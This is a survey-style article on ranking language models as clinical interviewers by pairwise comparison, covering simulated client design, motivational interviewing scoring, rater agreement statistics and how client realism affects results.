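# Comparing language models as clinical interviewers in pairs, with simulated clients and model or expert raters

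## What is being compared, and how one comparison runs

Pairwise comparison of clinical interviewers ranks language models by how well they conduct a conversation with a person seeking help. Each model under test, called the interviewer model, acts as clinician, counsellor or interviewer. It talks to a simulated client, a second language model playing a person from a written profile. One complete conversation is a session, and its text is the transcript. A rater then reads two transcripts, produced by two interviewer models with the same client, and gives a verdict by choosing the better one or calling a tie.

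The rater can be a person with clinical or counselling training (an expert rater) or another language model (a model rater, an approach known as LLM-as-a-judge). Usually the rater gives a separate verdict on each of several dimensions, such as empathy or exploration of thoughts. The main alternative to pairwise comparison is pointwise scoring, where the rater marks a single transcript on a fixed scale. *ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) and *PsychePass* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) present the two fullest versions of the pairwise procedure, both for counselling.

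### What interviewing skill consists of

A clinical interviewer has to obtain information and build a relationship in which the other person is willing to give it. *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (Takahashi, 2026) describes good interviewing as essential to correct diagnosis and to a strong relationship with the patient.

Interviewers rely on a few basic tools. An open question, such as "What are your evenings like?", invites more than a yes or no. A reflection is a statement that gives back to the client part of what they have just said. Pacing is the choice of when to press, wait, change the subject or offer advice. These tools build the working alliance, which *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes as agreement on goals, collaboration on the tasks of therapy, and an emotional bond between counsellor and client.

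A reflection can draw out an answer as a question does, and often a less rehearsed one, so more questions do not make a better interview. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) found that 9% of clinicians' messages contained no question, compared with 2% of a language model's.

An interviewer can also be better at one part of the skill and worse at another. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, human experts scored 4.25 for interviewing professionalism and the best language models 3.72, but the models scored higher for expressed empathy, at 2.16 against the experts' 1.22. A rater who had to name one overall winner would have to weigh professionalism against empathy, which is a good reason to ask about each dimension separately.

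A transcript doesn't capture some interviewing skills. Takahashi dropped two items, nonverbal behaviour and the pace and flow of the interview, from a 27-item medical interview rating scale because raters need audio and video to judge them. In a typed session, raters can judge pacing only by the order in which things happen and the number of turns before they do.

### Motivational interviewing and its scoring manual

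Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change rather than supply them. Suppose an invented client, Marta, drinks most evenings. If she says "I'd like to be up before my daughter is," she is using change talk, which is speech in favour of changing. If she says "That glass is the only hour of the day that's mine," she is using sustain talk, which is speech in favour of staying the same. An MI counsellor might acknowledge both sides and end with the change she wants: "The evenings are yours, and you want the mornings back as well."

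The standard scheme for scoring such sessions is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity manual, or MITI. In the version by Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, a trained coder listens to a random 20-minute segment, knowing beforehand which change the session is about. The coder gives four global scores from 1 to 5, starting from a default of 3:

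- Cultivating change talk: how actively the clinician encourages the client's language in favour of change.
- Softening sustain talk: how far the clinician avoids lingering on reasons to stay the same.
- Partnership: how far the clinician shares power and treats the client as the one who knows about their own life.
- Empathy: how well the clinician grasps the client's point of view. The manual separates this from warmth and sympathy, so a kind interviewer can still score low.

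The coder also counts behaviours, including questions (open and closed ones are counted together), affirmations, attempts to persuade, confrontations, and two kinds of reflection. A simple reflection adds little to what the client said: "You want to be up before her." A complex reflection adds meaning: "You don't want her to remember a closed bedroom door."

The counts give summary figures such as the ratio of reflections to questions. For fair practice, Moyers and colleagues suggest one reflection per question, with 40% of reflections being complex. For good practice, they suggest two per question, with 50% complex. These thresholds are based on expert opinion, and the manual contains no validity data for them.

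The MITI rates what the interviewer does, and under its manual coders should not penalise a clinician whose client offers no change talk despite real efforts to evoke it. This matters for simulated clients because a client model that agrees to change after three polite messages would produce plenty of change talk for almost any interviewer. A rater who rewarded the amount of change talk would mostly be rating the client.

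### Hill's three stages

MI suits conversations about changing a specific behaviour. For emotional support in general, Madani and Srihari took their dimensions from the psychologist Clara Hill, whose model of helping has three stages: exploration, insight and action. The helper first lets the client tell their story and feel understood, then offers new ways of seeing it, and only then turns to what the client might do. Madani and Srihari divided each stage into three dimensions. The lines in the right-hand column are invented.

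| Stage | Dimensions in ESC-Judge | What a helper might say to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Empathic understanding; encouraging emotional expression; exploring thoughts and narratives | "What goes through your mind when you hear her getting ready without you?" |
| Insight | Building trust first; assessing readiness for insight; gentle challenges and interpretations | "I may have this wrong, but I wonder if the wine also saves you from having to ask anyone for help." |
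| Action | Clarifying the desired change; ensuring readiness and collaboration; brainstorming and weighing options | "Which evening this week would be the easiest to try differently?" |

The order of the interviewer's messages matters as much as their content. The question about an easier evening is good practice in the twentieth message but poor practice in the second, when Marta has not yet said she wants anything to change.

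### Why exam questions and single replies miss the skill

An exam question already contains the relevant facts, so answering it doesn't require interviewing anyone. Medical educators have long had this problem with human candidates. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) cites evidence that written examinations do not reliably predict clinical competence.

Language models show a similar gap. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,000 published medical cases, once as a complete file and once as a patient whom the model had to question. Every model was less accurate when it had to question the patient, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points, and the model that ranked first with the complete file dropped to third. Poor questioning does not account for all of the loss, because the models also had to decide which examinations and tests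 to request.

In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best model reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement of the encounter in only 29.4%. It raised 89.9% of the topics that clinicians considered essential but made all the required tool calls, such as ordering tests, in only 44.1% of cases, so much of the shortfall came from actions it didn't take.

Conversation can improve or worsen a model's diagnoses. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher on diagnosis when it could talk to the patient than when it received a written intake summary, while DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 46.2 points lower. A model's score on written cases is therefore a poor guide to how well it diagnoses in an interview, and can be too high or too low.

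Both benchmarks concern diagnosis, which can be checked against a right answer, unlike counselling. Chen and colleagues argue that professional exams and case questions measure theoretical knowledge but don't test whether a model can handle a long, unstructured session.

Rating single replies gets closer but still leaves out most of what the MITI and Hill's model describe. A single reply can sound warm and perceptive without showing whether the interviewer remembers an earlier remark, notices that the client has gone quiet, or holds back advice until the client is ready for it. A test that stops after one reply also doesn't show how the interviewer handles the consequences of what it said. If a clumsy question makes Marta defensive, the interviewer should have to deal with her defensiveness for the next ten turns.

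### Where the design comes from

Medical schools hired people to play patients so that conversations would be realistic but repeatable. Howard Barrows trained the first of these standardised patients in 1963 at the University of Southern California, to portray a paraplegic patient with multiple sclerosis. In the 1970s Ronald Harden and colleagues developed the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through timed stations and perform set tasks, often with a standardised patient.

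The actor's script makes the examination fair because every candidate meets the same case, and the patient reveals certain things only to those who ask. Ravenda and colleagues copied this convention for their simulated patient, which answers the model's questions briefly in lay language and volunteers nothing further. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) draws the same parallel with standardised patients and OSCEs, for training models as well as testing them.

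*Assessing Motivational Interviewing Sessions with AI-Generated Patient Simulations* (Yosef, Zisquit and colleagues, 2024) was an early study to replace the actor playing the client with a language model. It combined a few traits, such as the habit, its duration, past attempts to stop and willingness to cooperate, into 96 client profiles. A separate model session then scored each conversation pointwise by filling in questionnaires about it.

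Choosing between two things is the older idea and comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental qualities. In 1927, Louis Thurstone worked out how to place things on a scale using only judgements about pairs. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that converts wins and losses into one strength score per competitor, and most rankings of language models now use it.

Model raters joined the design in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot replies and checked its choices against human ones. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, follows their set-up and takes as its benchmark their finding that two humans agreed on about 63% of pairs when ties counted and 81% when they did not. Pointwise model raters spread at the same time. Genovese and colleagues describe G-Eval, which had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write out evaluation steps for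 each criterion and then give a score.

### One comparison from start to finish

In this example, the client is Marta. In her profile, she is a 46-year-old bookkeeper who has drunk most evenings for six years and has stopped twice, for a few weeks each time. Her doctor sent her after a blood test. She starts out guarded and relaxes if she feels heard. She slept through her daughter's swimming final last month, but she is to disclose this only if the conversation turns to her mornings.

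Model A is the first to interview Marta. It asks how much she drinks, for how long, and whether her hands shake when she wakes up. By its sixth message, it is proposing a drinks diary and two dry days a week, and it helps her pick the days. Marta agrees and thanks it. Her mornings come up only in the question about shaking hands, to which she answers no.

Model B then interviews Marta, who has the same profile and no memory of the earlier session. It asks what she made of the doctor's advice. When she calls it a fuss about nothing, B replies, "You didn't choose to be here." She talks about her evenings, then her mornings, and eventually the swimming final. The session reaches its turn limit before either of them mentions a plan.

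The rater receives both transcripts, the definition of one dimension, and a question such as "Which interviewer did more to help the client explore her thoughts and personal story? Give your reasons, then answer A, B or tie." The rater chooses B. The researchers ask again with the transcripts in the opposite order, in case coming first gave one an advantage, and the rater still chooses the same interviewer. On another dimension, the two answers contradict each other, so the comparison counts as a tie under Madani and Srihari's rule.

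After nine dimensions the tally might look like this, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie:

| Stage | Verdicts on its three dimensions | B's share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | B, B, tie | 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 |
| Insight | B, tie, tie | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
| Action | A, A, tie | 0.5 / 3 = 0.17 |

A result from one client is weak evidence, since Marta may simply suit B, so the researchers repeat the comparison with other client profiles and average the shares. Under Madani and Srihari's rule, an average share above one half makes a model the preferred interviewer for that stage. If B averages 0.71 on exploration and 0.38 on action over 25 clients, B is preferred for exploration and A for action. They do not combine the three stages into one score. When many language models are compared, the Bradley–Terry model can turn the verdicts into a ranking, as Chen and colleagues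 do.

### How researchers measure agreement between raters

Everything in the tally depends on the rater, so researchers check whether a second rater would have reached the same verdicts. The obvious measure is the percentage of pairs on which the two agree. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins would also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

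Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. They find it more intuitive to think about disagreements. A kappa of 0.6 means that the raters disagree 40% as often as they would by chance.

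Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each model. Suppose there are no ties and each rater picks A in half of all pairs. By chance, they would both pick A in a quarter of pairs and both pick B in another quarter, which makes 50%. Now suppose A is much stronger and each rater picks it 90% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. Percentage agreement therefore means little unless the reader also knows how often each rater picked each model.

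Kappa in this form suits verdicts, which fall into categories. For numerical scores, such as the MITI's 1 to 5, researchers tend to use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which *Intraclass correlation* describes in general terms as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. When several raters score the same transcripts, the variance of interest comes from real differences between the transcripts. The rest comes from strict and lenient raters, or from a model rater giving different scores on different runs. If differences between transcripts account for three quarters of the variance, the ICC is 0.75. The ICC has several versions, such as one for a single rater's scores and one for the average of a panel. The ICC for a panel's average is generally higher, so two ICCs are comparable only if they are of the same kind.

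## How the simulated client is built and steered

Raters can judge only the transcripts, and the simulated client supplies half of each one. To build a client, researchers choose a source for the case and write a profile. They also decide which facts the client holds back, what prompts the client to reveal them, and what instructions the client model receives during the session.

### ClientCAST, an early design

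*Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents ClientCAST, a system built from 300 transcripts of counselling sessions on YouTube and Vimeo. A language model read each transcript and filled in a profile of the client's problem, reason for the visit, symptoms from a list of 61, and ratings on eight traits. The symptoms come from three standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general distress. The traits are the Big Five of personality psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) plus mood swings, reluctance to express feelings, and resistance to the therapist.

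One of these clients is Ricky, an actor in his late twenties whose friends worry about his methamphetamine use. He is sociable and disorganised, and he has missed a couple of auditions.

The client model receives the whole profile in one prompt, together with the original transcript. It has to copy the original client's way of talking but treat the new session as a first meeting with a different therapist. It also has to keep its replies short, vague and colloquial, and reveal details gradually, but nothing enforces this last rule. The model can see Ricky's whole story from the first message, including everything the human therapist drew out of him, and it may tell all of it in reply to the first friendly question.

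### Where the cases come from

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew the client profiles for *CARE-Bench*, a Chinese benchmark for counselling models, from more than 1,500 published case reports. GPT-4o sorted the contents of each report into fields such as family environment, life experiences and current concerns, and two psychologists corrected the results. The researchers then selected 500 profiles across eight topics, with at least 150 clients at the high end and 150 at the low end of each Big Five trait.

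The mix of clients affects the scores, because the counselling models did worse with clients who were low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness, high in neuroticism, or under 12 years old. A benchmark with few such clients would overstate how well its interviewer models perform.

For PsychePass, Chen and colleagues took anonymised data from an online counselling platform and had language models expand it into more than 10,000 profiles. They ranked the profiles by linguistic complexity, emotional intensity and relevance to counselling, and kept 100. Most of these clients are school pupils aged 13 to 17. Ranking by complexity and intensity probably favours expressive clients, so teenagers who give minimal answers are likely to be rare in the set.

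### ESC-Judge: a client assembled from sampled parts

Madani and Srihari don't start from a real person. A chain of small programs, some of them calling GPT-4o, assembles each client for ESC-Judge:

1. A sampler draws a stressor, such as eviction or a missed promotion, from about 50 options in six categories.
2. GPT-4o adds gender, age, family status and occupation to fit the stressor. It lists several candidates and takes one at random, which gives more variety than asking for a single answer.
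3. GPT-4o invents the client's history. It lists 20 kinds of life event, takes one at random, writes 25 scenarios of that kind and again takes one at random. It does this one to four times.
4. A second sampler draws behavioural traits from a catalogue with five categories and 13 sub-categories. These include thinking habits such as catastrophising, style of response to the therapist, trust in the process, and ways of coping.
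5. A final agent merges the parts, looks for contradictions and rewrites the role without adding new information.

The final check is needed because random draws can contradict each other. For example, the catalogue contains "emotionally stable" as a personality trait and "emotionally volatile" as an emotional baseline, and the sampling can give one client both. The second step already rules out some implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old retired veteran.

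Choosing one option from each sub-category gives 373,248 possible combinations of traits, but the experiments had only 25 clients. Random sampling also ignores how common each trait is among people who seek help. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for mental health clients, deals with this by drawing attributes in proportions based on epidemiological data. Madani and Srihari acknowledge that their catalogue cannot cover the full range of personalities and cultures, and that its assumptions are largely Western.

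During the session, GPT-4o plays the client using the finished role and the conversation so far. The session ends after 20 turns, or earlier if a small classifier detects a farewell. The classifier is there because two language models tend to keep thanking each other. It misses about 30% of real endings but almost never cuts off a conversation that is still going.

### Hidden facts and what brings them out

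In Marta's example, the missed swimming final should come up only if the interviewer gets her talking about her mornings. If the client's prompt includes this fact from the start, the researchers must rely on the client model to withhold it. Several newer designs therefore keep such facts out of the prompt. Evoke-Sim, the client in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), receives its motivations and barriers only once the counsellor draws them out.

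Sabour and colleagues divide the client's profile into two layers. The prompt always contains what a client would readily show, such as age, current concern and usual manner towards a therapist. They split everything else into separate memories, each labelled with the level of trust at which the client will share it, the subjects that make it relevant, and whether the client feels uncomfortable when the conversation approaches it. Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, a model judges how the therapist's behaviour affected the client and raises or lowers trust by 0.25 or 0.5.

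Suppose Marta's memory of the swimming final requires a trust level of 3.5 and has "mornings" as a relevant subject. Model A asks early whether her hands shake when she wakes up. The subject matches, but trust is still 2.5, so the memory stays out of the prompt. The prompt indicates only that the question touches a sensitive area, and Marta gives a curt answer or changes the subject. Her evasion is useful because an attentive interviewer could notice it and return to the subject later. Model B first gains four trust increases of 0.25 each, which raise trust from 2.5 to 3.5, and then asks about her mornings. The memory enters the prompt, and Marta can talk about it.

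*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, still under development, that uses a similar double condition. A hidden fact becomes available only when trust is high enough and a specific opening condition has been met. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays level when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive. The system also removes locked facts before updating the patient's running memory of the session, so that they can't leak through it.

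These rules rightly make disclosure depend on how the interviewer behaves, but they also mean that a model inside the simulated client evaluates the interviewer before the rater does. If the model that updates trust raises it too readily in response to stock phrases of sympathy, interviewer models that use them will elicit more secrets, and their transcripts will look better to the rater.

### InterviewPlayground: two hundred memories and some forgetting

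Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, simulate participants in research interviews, on subjects such as weight management, and not people in counselling. From the literature on interviewing they collected 20 characteristics of interviewees that affect how an interview goes, and merged most of them into six traits:

- knowledge of the topic
- understanding of the questions
- capacity for self-reflection
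- memory
- verbosity
- willingness to disclose

Each simulated participant is low, medium or high on each trait. The researchers set the proportions to match what real participants from the same populations reported about themselves, except for verbosity, which they measured from the length of real answers.

A language model then writes 200 memories for each participant. The interviewer has to find the six that contain insights from a published interview study. The other 194 concern the rest of the person's life. The traits shape the memories. A participant with a poor memory gets vague and sometimes inconsistent ones, and a reserved participant has more of them labelled as sensitive.

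When the interviewer asks a question, the program looks for the five memories closest to it. It represents the question and each memory as a vector, a list of numbers that captures the meaning of the text, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. This measure is the cosine similarity. The program then adds random noise to imitate forgetting:

score of memory i = cos(q, mᵢ) + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0

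Here q is the vector for the question, mᵢ the vector for the memory and εᵢ the noise, whose size depends on the participant's memory trait. Suppose Marta were built this way, and a question about her mornings had a similarity of 0.61 with her memory of the swimming final. Without noise, she would remember the final if the fifth-best score were 0.55. A noise value of −0.10 would lower its score to 0.51, and she would talk about something else. A later question on the same subject starts a new search, which may retrieve the memory. Interviewers therefore benefit from asking again in different words, whereas with a trust threshold they benefit from building a relationship first.

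The client model receives the five memories, the conversation so far, a short description of the person and the six traits. It is also instructed to avoid typical habits of language models, so the participant should hesitate, mention only the one or two causes that come to mind, and stop without a hopeful conclusion. For a reserved participant, a phrase like "I just deal with it" has to be the whole answer.

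Ivey and colleagues left out two further traits, hostile non-cooperation and mental or physical impairment, because they are complex, high-stakes and relatively rare. A psychiatric interviewer has to be able to handle both, even if they are rare in research interviews.

### Instructions that change at every turn

A client model tends to drift from its role during a long session. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which speakers moved away from their assigned personas even though each line fitted the one before it. Mental health personas were the hardest to maintain.

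*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared five ways of renewing the instructions for simulated people with ADHD, using four language models. All five slowed persona drift, but none stopped it. Instructions about specific behaviours worked best, reducing the rate of decline later in the conversation by 87% compared with no intervention. Adaptively timed reminders worked no better than reminders on a fixed schedule.

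Some designs decide what the client will do before a language model writes the reply. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps. The first step determines the client's state of mind. Clients deny the problem at first. They start to consider change when the counsellor mentions the specific motivation in their profile, and they start to plan once the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs that hold them back.

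The second step chooses an action, such as denying, hesitating or accepting. A language model estimates how likely each action is in the current conversation. The program averages this estimate with how often clients in recorded sessions took that action when they were in the same state and equally receptive to the counsellor. If the model gives Marta a 10% chance of hesitating and the recorded frequency is 50%, the average is 30%. The third step selects a fact from the profile if the action needs one, and the fourth writes the reply.

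The rule about motivation is strict, so if Marta's profile lists her daughter as her reason to change, an interviewer that finds another good reason, such as her health, may still fail to motivate her.

Mohta and colleagues also choose the behaviour first. Their program selects one of 672 combinations of feeling, attitude to the clinician, kind of reply and strength, and uses ratings of earlier replies to learn which combinations suit which situations.

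### PsychePass: a script with planned tests

In PsychePass, Chen and colleagues plan the whole session in advance. They write a script for each client and rebuild the client's prompt at every turn:

P⁽ᵗ⁾ = Ψ(C, φₜ, dₜ, t)

The procedure Ψ builds the prompt P⁽ᵗ⁾ for turn t from the client's profile C, the current phase of the session φₜ and the skill to be tested dₜ. The prompt specifies the theme of the client's next message, the main emotion, any memories that come up, a way of speaking and, where appropriate, a form of resistance. The recent conversation follows, so the client can still respond to what the interviewer has just said.

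The five phases come from single-session therapy, an approach that treats one meeting as a complete course of help. In the example script, the client is Li Hua, a 14-year-old perfectionist who keeps forgetting to thank classmates who help her. Turns 1–5 build the relationship, turns 6–10 identify her perfectionism as a pattern, and turns 11–25 reach the central conflict and its painful history. In turns 26–35, her leaf collection helps her take a gentler view of imperfection. Turns 36–40 review and end the session, and four further turns are unscripted.

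The client's messages test nine skills at planned points. The examples below paraphrase those in the paper.

| Skill | What the client says | What the interviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | Everyone else has fun together, and I end up alone | Recognise the unspoken wish for company |
| Skill | I wish I could talk to my father face to face, but he has died | Use a suitable therapeutic technique |
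| Suggestion | What should I do tonight to fix my schedule? | Give concrete, feasible advice |
| Reframing | I failed one interview, so nobody will ever hire me | Help the client see the failure differently |
| Progression | I think I finally understand why I get angry | Move on to the next phase |
| Trauma | Loud noises put me back in the car accident | Offer safety and validation |
| Crisis | I have been saving up my pills | Assess the danger and plan for safety |
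| Ethics | Could we meet for coffee? | Keep the relationship professional |
| Memory | The trouble with my brother has happened again | Recall what the client said about it earlier |

The remark about the dead father gives the interviewer an opening to use the empty-chair technique from Gestalt therapy, in which the client speaks to an empty chair as if the absent person were sitting in it. The rater looks at how each interviewer model responded to the remark. The test is precise but narrow, since a counsellor could have good reasons to stay with the client's grief before proposing an exercise.

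The unscripted turns also test progression, which is whether the interviewer moves the session forward by itself. They come after a phase has clearly ended, when the client has no new topic to bring up. Raters also judge empathy, engagement and diversity of language over the whole session.

### Free, guided and scripted clients

Chen and colleagues divide earlier simulations into free-form chat and guided chat, and call their own method scripted probing. ClientCAST is free-form by their classification. ESC-Judge and InterviewPlayground are also free-form by the same standard, because their clients have a character and a history but the conversation has no planned course.

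CARE-Bench guides its simulated clients with principles. Ten psychologists talked to the clients and commented on whatever seemed lifelike or false, and the researchers turned the comments into an average of about five principles per client. For example, one irritable client should stubbornly reject suggestions at first and show helplessness later. At each turn, the client model drafts a reply. The system turns the principles into yes-or-no questions, selects those that apply at that moment, checks the draft against them, and has it revised until it passes. The principles control how the client reacts, but the interviewer still has a large influence on where the conversation goes.

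The main argument for a script is that a free conversation may never reach a suicide risk or a traumatic memory, and then the transcripts can't show how the interviewer would handle one. With a script, every interviewer model has to respond to the pills and the invitation to coffee. Chen and colleagues argue that unscripted sessions wander and show little beyond generic empathy. This is plausible, but their experiments test the judging and include no unscripted clients for comparison.

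The drawback is that the client's script drives the conversation. Li Hua starts to see imperfection differently at turn 26 because the script has reached that phase, whatever the interviewer did in the previous 25 turns. By the end, she has her own coping plan, whether the interviewer was good or poor. Because both transcripts contain the same progress, raters can't mistake an easy client for a skilled interviewer, but much of the penalty for mistakes is also lost. A clumsy question that would put a real client on the defensive for ten minutes may have no effect beyond the next reply.

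Chen and colleagues acknowledge that therapists often guide real sessions and that a client-driven conversation may limit what the test shows about leadership. They suggest that a future version could use a client who only responds. Only four of the 44 turns are unscripted, which is a small sample of an interviewer's ability to lead. Scripts suit tests of skills that are rarely needed but very important, such as responding to a crisis. A free or guided client is a better test of pacing and of judging when a client is ready for advice.

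### Checking consistency and realism

Sabour and colleagues check the simulated client's profile before the session. They use fixed rules to catch impossible combinations, such as a child with an alcohol problem. A model judge then compares the whole profile with the original case and sends it back for correction until it passes.

Other checks test whether the client stayed in character. For ClientCAST, Wang, Xiao and colleagues had a language model extract a new profile from each simulated session, then compared it with the original using the F1 score, which is 1 when the client shows all the assigned features and no others. Clients played by Llama 3-70B scored 0.85 for symptoms and 0.78 for traits, and those played by GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and 0.60. Symptom scores are higher partly because clients often show vaguely worded symptoms, such as feeling nervous, even without instructions to do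 so.

The simulated clients also varied with the model that played them. Clients played by GPT-3.5 tended to be more resilient than their profiles described, and clients played by Llama 3-70B tended to be more sensitive. Claude 3 Haiku's replies were about three times as long as the original clients' replies, and GPT-3.5's were about a third as long.

Yang and colleagues compared their four-step client with one that simply had the profile in its prompt. They used GPT-4 to check whether the motivation, plans and other details in each simulated session matched those in the recorded session with the same client. Psychology experts rated realism from 1 to 5.

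| Measure | Profile in the prompt | Four-step client | Recorded client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the right motivation | 53% | 73% | – |
| Sessions with the right plan for change | 55% | 69% | – |
| Correlation with the recorded client's receptivity | 0.31 | 0.58 | – |
| Realism, rated by experts | 2.38 | 3.16 | 4.72 |

The extra steps helped on every measure, but the realism scores remained well below those of the recorded clients. In a separate test, experts rated how receptive the simulated clients seemed, and their ratings correlated at 0.86 with the level the researchers had set. The evidence is thin, however, because the experts were co-authors on the paper and rated realism for only six clients, and the recorded sessions are demonstrations by actors.

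CARE-Bench tests the effect of expert guidance on simulated clients. Two psychology professionals each talked to 50 clients, with and without the principles guiding the clients, for at least ten turns and rated them on a seven-point scale. The principles raised the average rating for authenticity from 5.85 to 6.25 and for challenging the counsellor from 3.83 to 4.08. Both gains are statistically significant, but the guided clients still scored only just above the middle of the scale for challenging the counsellor.

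The best realism result comes from InterviewPlayground. Ivey and colleagues had three experienced qualitative researchers rate 50 interview excerpts with simulated participants and 50 with real people, without knowing which were which. On a four-point scale, the simulated participants averaged 3.51 and the humans 3.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result looks much better than the one for Yang and colleagues' clients, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much older model than InterviewPlayground's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and simulated people under pressure to change their behaviour. Their experts judged sessions, while Ivey and colleagues' experts saw six-turn excerpts, which are too short to reveal a gradual drift out of character.

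The same experts tried to identify the traits assigned to each simulated participant. Ivey and colleagues compared the experts' answers with the assigned traits using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.89 for verbosity and between 0.50 and 0.52 for knowledge, understanding, disclosure and self-reflection. It was only 0.27 for memory, since a reader of the transcript can't tell a forgotten event from one that never happened.

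## What simulated clients get wrong, and how it changes who wins

The main fault of simulated clients is that they are too easy to interview. They disclose their problems early, agree readily and improve when expected to. In the example session, Marta accepted the drinks diary that model A proposed. A real client might have changed the subject, or agreed and never opened the diary. If every client agrees, a hasty interviewer reaches a plan as reliably as a careful one.

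Training language models to be helpful prepares them poorly to play reluctant clients. Published counselling transcripts don't correct this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compliance* that these transcripts seldom show resistance, because ethical and privacy constraints tend to keep difficult sessions out of open datasets.

### Simulated clients beside human role-players

In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2025) had students and a language model play clients from the same case studies. They recorded 64 chats in which one student counselled another and 74 in which students counselled a simulated client. A classifier then labelled each sentence by its function.

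| Share of sentences | Human role-player as client | Simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explores the problem | 59% | 45% |
| Client talks about solutions | 11% | 18% |
| Client says goodbye and closes | 6% | 12% |
| Counsellor reflects or clarifies facts | 26% | 36% |
| Counsellor steers the conversation | 23% | 12% |

The simulated clients stated their problem quickly and moved on to solving it, and the counsellors did about half as much steering. This is a problem for a test of interviewers, because easy clients give them little chance to show that they can guide a difficult conversation.

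The human clients were role-playing students, so the comparison doesn't show how people seeking help behave. Some of the students who counselled the simulated client also came from a different degree programme. The client model was Mixtral 8x7B, which was compressed to reply faster and is now very old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

Newer models still have this fault. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. One possible reason, from *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, is that larger models may sound so coherent and self-aware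 that they resemble a therapist more than a patient.

How often a simulated client cooperates depends heavily on its design. Liu and colleagues had four simulators talk to the same counselling model and measured the share of each client's reactions that were cooperative. The rate was 88% for Patient-Ψ, which puts a profile of the client's beliefs in the prompt, and 79% for AnnaAgent, which adds random emotions. It was 62% for the four-step client by Yang and colleagues, set to be unreceptive, and 61% for ResistClient, which Liu and colleagues trained on sessions rewritten to include resistance. They give no rate for real clients, so the figures don't show how much cooperation would be realistic.

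### Where people and a model rater disagreed

A client can also resist unconvincingly. Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct, their client with trust thresholds, with three of these earlier designs. Each simulator played 40 clients in 15-turn sessions with the same therapist model. Annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 of the 160 sessions, with three annotators per session, without knowing which simulator had produced them. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 using the same guidelines. The table gives scores from 1 to 5 on three of the five dimensions.

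| Simulator | Pace of disclosure: people / model | Quality of resistance: people / model | Realism: people / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| Four-step client | 3.05 / 3.33 | 3.15 / 3.83 | 2.83 / 3.17 |
| PatientAct | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 3.85 |

Human raters put PatientAct first on all five dimensions. The model rater put Patient-Ψ first for pace of disclosure and for coherence, and the four-step client first for resistance. Yet in Sabour and colleagues' example session, Patient-Ψ reveals the central problem in its relationship by the fourth turn and is proposing its own solutions by the middle of the session. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 to 0.37, depending on the dimension. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, which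 limits how well any rater could have matched them.

The gap widened when the researchers removed parts of PatientAct. One version skipped the steps that choose the client's emotional reaction and behaviour before each reply. People scored this version lower than the full one for resistance (2.98 against 3.82), but the model rater scored it higher (3.45 against 3.25) and preferred it on all five dimensions. A team that used this model rater to improve its simulated client would have removed a part that people valued.

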